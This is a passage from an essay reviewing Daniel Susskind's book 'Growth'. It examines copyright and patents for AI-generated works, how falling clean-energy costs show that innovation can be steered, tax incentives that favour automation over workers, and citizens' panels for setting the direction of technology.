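Since 1988 British law has given copyright in computer-generated works with no human author to whoever made the arrangements necessary to create them. On paper, this gives AI output some of the protection that Susskind wants. The government found minimal evidence that anyone uses this protection or that it affects innovation, and now proposes to remove it. Works that people create with AI's help would keep their copyright.

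The United States has no equivalent rule and attracts more investment in AI than Britain does. Its Copyright Office has registered hundreds of works that include AI-generated material, but it refuses those made purely by AI. Mills reports that in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to this policy from the computer scientist Stephen Thaler.

The textbook example also counts against Susskind here. The textbook's author needed copyright protection to recover £60,000. If an AI system makes a picture in seconds for a few pence, somebody will make that picture without any promise of exclusive rights, and protection would only stop others from using it. In *AI has no copyright?*, the copyright scholar Guadamuz (2026) describes people telling AI artists that they will copy the artists' work because nobody owns it. One of those artists made several more videos after one went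 viral.

Thaler also tried to patent inventions that he said his AI system, DABUS, had made on its own. The UK Supreme Court ruled in December 2023 that an inventor must be a person, as an American appeals court had in 2022. The British judges added that the result might well have been different if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and to have used DABUS as a tool. A chemist who finds a drug with AI's help can therefore try to patent it as her own invention.

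### How much discovery could copyright reform release?

Susskind accuses the creative industries of blocking "the use and re-use of new ideas", but copyright doesn't cover ideas. Anyone may use the facts, methods and concepts in a protected work as long as they don't copy how the author expressed them. In October 2026 a developer named Brandon Thomas released free versions of seven Adobe programs, including a rival to Photoshop, which he reportedly built with Claude Opus 5.5. *Recreating Adobe* (Guadamuz, 2026) reports that Thomas says he worked from public specifications and from watching how the programs behave, without copying Adobe's code. If so, existing copyright law already allowed him to reuse Adobe's ideas.

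When a company develops a new drug, a publisher may hold copyright in the article that describes the molecule, while the company has a patent on the molecule and keeps part of the manufacturing process secret. Copyright reform would let an AI system train on the article, but it would not reveal the secret process or let a rival make the drug. AlphaFold did not need copyright reform, because biologists had put the protein structures it learned from in a free public archive.

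Copyright does slow some research. White, a doctoral student in intellectual property, argues in *Copyright maximalism will stifle a research-intensive digital economy* that universities and the NHS should pay no licence fee for using AI on published work. British law already lets them mine texts for non-commercial research if they have lawful access, so the law restricts companies most. The BioIndustry Association, most of whose members are small life-science firms, told the government that uncertainty over terms of use makes it harder to get datasets for AI. An exception for commercial research would solve part of this problem, and it could exclude novels and songs.

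The best argument that copyright affects discovery is probably that scientists also use general-purpose models, which developers train on vast amounts of copyrighted text. If American courts rejected fair use and developers had to license all of that text, the models might become worse or more expensive. But that depends much more on American judges than on whether British ministers confront the creative industries.

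Nobody has shown that copyright reform in Britain would produce much growth. Cambridge researchers found no proof that it would increase investment, according to the Bennett Institute for Public Policy's *Government’s proposed ‘opt-out’ model for training AI* (2025). The government, which had favoured the reform, calls its evidence on how copyright affects AI development "limited and uncertain".

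Susskind's complaint that the law under-protects what AI produces is more convincing for patents than for copyright, because a molecule still needs years of expensive trials after the AI has produced it, while a picture is already finished. If no person contributed enough to count as the inventor, the patent may be invalid, and a company would hesitate to pay for trials that its rivals could profit from. Regulators reduce this problem by giving new drugs some years of protection from copies even without a patent. The problem hardly arises while scientists use AI as a tool, but it would become serious if machines replaced them, as Susskind thinks they might.

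## Solar power: can AI-driven growth be steered in the same way?

Susskind wants more ideas, but he also cares which ideas people look for. Growth has done enormous good. In 1820 eight people in ten lived in extreme poverty, and today one in ten does. But Susskind also blames growth for climate damage, wider inequality, threats to work, weaker politics and the decline of communities that lost their industries. He calls this conflict between benefits and harms the growth dilemma.

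Susskind links AI to two of these harms, the threats to work and to politics. He thinks it is causing disruption in both that we may be unable to control. He proposes redirecting technological progress, and his main evidence that this can work is solar power.

### Trade-offs that shrink and trade-offs that remain

Supporters of "degrowth" want rich economies to produce and consume less. Susskind thinks this would be a disaster. If the world froze average income at its present level, he writes, it would have to leave 800 million people in extreme poverty or cut the incomes of the other 7.1 billion. This argument does not apply to every version of degrowth. The economist Timothée Parrique, who replies to the book in *A response to Daniel Susskind*, wants mainly rich economies to shrink, so that poorer ones could still grow.

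Susskind doesn't always put growth first either. De Valence (2025), in *Review of Daniel Susskind's Growth*, writes that Susskind thinks societies should avoid trade-offs where they can, weaken them where they can't, and accept the rest. Better technology can weaken a trade-off; clean electricity, for example, lets a country produce more while emitting less. A society might accept a trade-off by adopting a wealth tax to reduce inequality, even if the tax slowed growth. Free trade is another hard case, because it can make a country richer while ruining the towns that used to make what the country now imports.

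Thomas (2025), in *Review of “Growth”*, objects that giving growth a lower priority leads towards the degrowth that Susskind criticises. Susskind partly agrees. On the podcast The Creative Process, he placed himself at the mild end of the degrowth spectrum, where people accept some loss of growth in exchange for other things, but he wouldn't make a smaller economy the goal.

### What happened to the cost of cutting emissions

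Susskind uses solar power as an example of weakening a trade-off. He says that in 2008 the economist Nicholas Stern estimated that cutting emissions by 80% would cost 2% of GDP. By 2020, Susskind says, the Climate Change Committee, which advises the British government, had estimated that eliminating emissions would cost 0.5% of GDP.

The first figure wrongly combines two estimates. Stern's 2% was the cost, as a share of world GDP, of keeping carbon dioxide in the atmosphere at a safe level, according to BusinessGreen's *Stern claims cost of curbing climate change has doubled*. The Committee on Climate Change's *Building a low-carbon economy* (2008) puts the cost of an 80% cut in British emissions at 1–2% of GDP in 2050.

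The second figure is at the bottom of a range, which Mark Maslin, a climatologist at University College London, gave as 0.5–0.9% of GDP in comments to the Science Media Centre. The Committee on Climate Change's *The Sixth Carbon Budget* (2020) gives the figure as less than 1% of GDP throughout the next 30 years. The target was also net zero, which allows some emissions if the country removes an equal amount from the air.

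Susskind is still right that the estimated cost has fallen. Even if we compare the bottom of the first range with the top of the second, Britain could now eliminate its net emissions for about what it had expected to pay for an 80% cut. The estimate has since fallen again, to about 0.2% of GDP a year in the Climate Change Committee's *The Seventh Carbon Budget* (2025), partly because the committee changed its methods and the period it covered. When the committee varied its assumptions in a supplementary analysis, the estimate stayed between 0% and 0.5%.

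These are forecasts, and they subtract later savings from earlier spending. Adair Turner, who chaired the committee in 2008, wrote in the NZ Herald that extra investment would reach about £50 billion a year by 2030, or 2% of GDP. Savings would overtake new investment only in the mid-2040s. For a family that has to buy a heat pump this year, the trade-off may be almost as strong as before.

### How much of this was solar, and how much was policy?

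Susskind's most striking figure is a 200-fold fall in the price of solar technology, but solar was not the main reason British estimates fell. The Climate Change Committee's *Building back better* (2020) attributes the fall to offshore wind and a range of cheap new solutions in every sector. In 2008 the committee expected solar power to stay expensive in Britain because the country gets too little sun. By 2025 it was planning for 82 gigawatts of solar capacity by 2040, nearly as much as the 88 it wanted from offshore wind. A gigawatt of offshore wind, however, produces far more electricity over a year than a gigawatt of solar.

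Susskind gives no starting date for the 200-fold fall in solar prices, saying only that it happened over "the past few decades" in SAP's *Technology answers the growth dilemma*, an interview with the software company. The date matters because he credits the fall to about two decades of taxes, subsidies, regulations and changing social norms. A 200-fold fall works out to 23% a year over 20 years, or 12% a year over 40. Solar panels have been getting cheaper since the 1970s, so the fall probably began well before most of the policies he has in mind.

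Britain's emissions are better evidence that policy can work. Since 2008, when Parliament introduced legally binding limits called carbon budgets, emissions have fallen more than twice as fast as before, mostly because renewable power replaced coal. This doesn't show how much each tax or subsidy contributed, but at least some of them very likely did.

### Why incentives affect what people invent

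Susskind's claim rests on directed technological change, the theory that prices, taxes, rules and norms affect which technologies people invent, as well as how many. Daron Acemoglu did much to develop the theory, and in 2012 he, Philippe Aghion and two colleagues applied it to climate change.

Suppose a laboratory can make either gas turbines or solar panels 10% cheaper. If the world spends £100 billion a year on turbines and £1 billion on panels, cheaper turbines would save buyers £10 billion a year, while cheaper panels would save them £100 million. The laboratory will work on turbines, and once turbines improve, the next laboratory has even less reason to choose solar.

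A carbon tax makes gas more expensive, but the solar market may still be too small to attract researchers. The 2012 paper therefore concluded that when dirty technology has a large lead, governments should subsidise clean research as well as tax pollution. Susskind puts more weight on the tax. In *Growth*, as Parrique quotes it, he calls a carbon tax an "obvious starting point" and says that a large enough one might be sufficient. But the theory he draws on suggests that governments should not rely on a tax alone.

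Subsidies don't have to last forever, though. Once solar power is cheaper than gas, companies will choose it and researchers will improve it without help.

### Cleaner electricity is not the same as green growth

Parrique accuses Susskind of generalising from the price of solar panels to the whole environment. Electricity provides only about 20% of the energy that people and businesses use worldwide, and most of the rest comes from oil, gas and coal. Cheap panels will not stop deforestation or protect wildlife. Some climate policies also add to other environmental damage. For example, an electric car needs 2.3 times as many minerals as a conventional one.

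The 20% figure is less of a problem than it looks, because electricity can do much of what other fuels do now. In the committee's plan for Britain, three-quarters of cars and vans are electric by 2040, about half of homes have heat pumps, and electricity's share of industrial energy rises from 26% to 61%. British emissions fell by about half between 1990 and 2023 while the economy grew much larger, although that count excludes emissions from making imported goods.

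Parrique's argument is stronger for environmental damage other than carbon emissions. A carbon tax gives nobody a reason to protect a wetland or use less plastic. If Susskind is right about incentives, each kind of damage needs its own incentive, and most don't yet have one as strong as those for clean power. Parrique says that no country has reduced its total ecological footprint while its economy grew, and the example of solar power doesn't refute that.

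Shrinking the economy wouldn't be enough either. If a country produced 10% less in the same way as before, its emissions would fall by about 10%, but they need to fall nearly to zero. Parrique accepts that degrowth has to work alongside cleaner production, so his approach relies on much of the same technology as Susskind's.

### Taxing workers and machines

Susskind thinks a society that values work should favour technologies that complement workers, by making them more productive at the tasks they keep, over technologies that substitute for workers by taking over their tasks. His main example for AI is the American tax system, which he told SAP has instead taxed hiring a worker at a higher effective rate than buying a machine in every year since 1981.

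This matches the estimates by Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation* (2020), which run to 2018. They put the tax on labour at about 25.5%. The tax on equipment and software fell from about 20% in 2000 to about 10% in the 2010s and about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. About half the fall up to 2017 came from rules that let companies deduct the cost of equipment sooner.

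Suppose a worker who processes invoices wants to take home $40,000 a year. Software that could do the job costs $44,000 a year to run and replace, and its investors want another $4,000 in profit after tax. The government taxes the worker's whole pay but only the profit on the software.

| Tax rates | Yearly cost of worker | Yearly cost of software |
|---|---|---|
| No taxes | $40,000 | $48,000 |
| 25.5% on labour, 5% on software | $53,700 | $48,200 |
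| 18.2% on labour, 26.7% on software | $48,900 | $49,500 |

Without taxes, the worker is cheaper than the software, so the company keeps the worker. At the rates in the second row, the company saves $5,500 by switching to software. At the rates in the last row, which Acemoglu and colleagues consider best for the economy, the worker is cheaper again. Bringing back the 20% tax on software from 2000 would not be enough to make the worker cheaper, since it would raise the software's cost only to $49,000. In this example, most of the bias comes from the tax on work.

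Moving to the best rates would raise American employment by about 4%, which is a lot of jobs. But it would reduce the range of automated tasks by only about 4%, so a tax reform of this size would not change AI's direction much. The estimates also concern which machines companies choose to use. Susskind's argument depends on taxes changing which machines people invent, which the paper covers only in theory, leaving the size of the effect to later research.

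Two economists raised further doubts in comments published with the paper. Eric Zwick pointed to evidence that when tax breaks led American companies to buy more equipment, those companies also paid more in wages, and their employment stayed the same or rose. Lawrence Katz cited French research in which automation increased employment in industries that faced foreign competition. A company that doesn't automate may lose its customers to a foreign competitor that does, and its workers would then lose their jobs anyway.

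Cutting the tax on work avoids most of these problems because the government does not have to decide which machines are bad, but it would need to replace the lost revenue.

### Why AI is harder to steer than energy

Katz also doubted that tax officials could tell software that displaces workers from software that helps them. This difficulty is the biggest difference between AI and solar power. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it, and officials can calculate emissions from the fuel people burn. But the same AI model may help one solicitor take on more clients while another firm uses it to avoid hiring a trainee, and a tax inspector could not distinguish the two uses by metering the model.

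Solar power can also beat coal on price alone, because a kettle works equally well on electricity from either. AI designed to help workers may not have this advantage, because an employer who buys an AI tool to help an accountant still has to pay the accountant. If AI alone could do the work nearly as well, the employer would have a reason to drop the accountant, however good the tool was. Support for AI that helps workers might then have to continue indefinitely, whereas support for solar could end.

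Susskind's aims for AI can also conflict with each other. Cheap legal advice from a machine would make society fairer by helping tenants who can't afford a solicitor, but it would threaten solicitors' jobs. Lower emissions had opponents too, but everyone could at least agree on what to measure. Susskind also ties AI to political harm, but in the article and the SAP interview he offers nothing on politics as specific as the tax example.

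The economist Joshua Gans argues in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026) that confining AI to safe uses, as Acemoglu suggests, would slow discovery and leave experiments to a few people. The British committee's mistake about solar in 2008 supports him, since it shows that experts who plan a technology's future can easily misjudge it. His argument is stronger against telling developers what to build than against changing the prices they face.

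### Who should choose the direction?

Susskind thinks incentives should reflect what people want as citizens as well as consumers. A shopper may use the self-checkout because it is quicker and still wish the town had more jobs. The shop learns from its sales that customers want speed, but it has no reason to act on their wish for more jobs.

In her December article for the Bennett School of Public Policy, Diane Coyle asks what higher productivity is for. She notes that an hour of good reading light took three hours of work to pay for in the mid-nineteenth century and less than half a second by the late twentieth. Electricity generation is now only about 2% of Britain's GDP. Once a technology has solved a problem cheaply, growth has to come from problems that people still want to solve. Coyle expects value to shift towards human relationships. If she is right, a policy aimed only at increasing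 AI output would have the wrong goal.

In his interview with The Creative Process, Susskind says it is "probably a mistake" to build these wider values into a "morally enriched" GDP. To add pollution and unemployment to a single number, a statistician has to decide how many tonnes of carbon are as bad as one lost job. That is a moral judgment, and Susskind does not think statistical offices should make it. According to Wolters Kluwer's *What's it all about*, he prefers a dashboard that shows GDP beside other measures, so that people can see the trade-offs and argue about them.

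He proposes that they debate in mini-publics, which are groups of citizens, usually chosen by lot, who study a public question and recommend an answer. According to de Valence, assemblies of 100 or more people would consider major issues, and panels of 30 or more would consider smaller ones, such as where to build a hospital.

The Climate Change Committee used a citizens' panel for its 2025 advice. The panel accepted higher ticket prices as a way to limit flying, which it saw as optional. For heating and driving, which it saw as necessities, it preferred public money to higher prices, and it rejected policies that would punish people who could not afford to switch. A cost model would not have produced these sensible distinctions. But the panel was advising on how to reach a target that Parliament had already set, while a panel on AI would first have to decide what the target was.

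Thomas asks why Susskind trusts the general public over ethicists. A panel of citizens could hear from philosophers, just as it hears from engineers, and still make the decision itself. She could object more strongly to the list of values Susskind has already drawn up, which includes a healthy climate, fair distribution, strong communities and good work, because citizens may choose differently. If a panel decided that cheap goods matter more than saving a declining industry, Susskind would have to accept that or admit that some of his aims were never up for debate.

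Thomas also thinks Susskind's proposals add little, because governments already have carbon taxes and subsidies for renewable energy. That criticism is fair on climate, but on work, American tax policy has moved away from what Susskind proposes.

### Should machines replace researchers?

Susskind's plans for research do not fit easily with his wish to protect work. He wants AI to complement researchers by helping them find ideas, but in *Growth* he also allows for systems that replace them. Research is well paid and many people find it meaningful, so it is the kind of work he says societies should protect. He also wants far more people to do it.

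He could reply that the purpose of research is to find things out. A patient with cancer doesn't care whether a person or a machine discovered the drug, and a new drug can create work for the people who make it, test it and prescribe it. So a machine may substitute for a few researchers while complementing many other workers. But you could defend almost any automation this way, including the self-checkout, which makes shopping cheaper for everyone.

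Acemoglu and colleagues offer a better test for which uses of AI to encourage. They would discourage automation where a machine is barely better than a person, because the economy gains little and a worker loses a job. Where machines are much better, they think subsidies are often the best policy. AlphaFold easily qualifies for a subsidy under this test, but a system that wrote ordinary papers slightly more cheaply than a young scientist would not. Subsidising that system would give companies and universities another reason not to hire young scientists.
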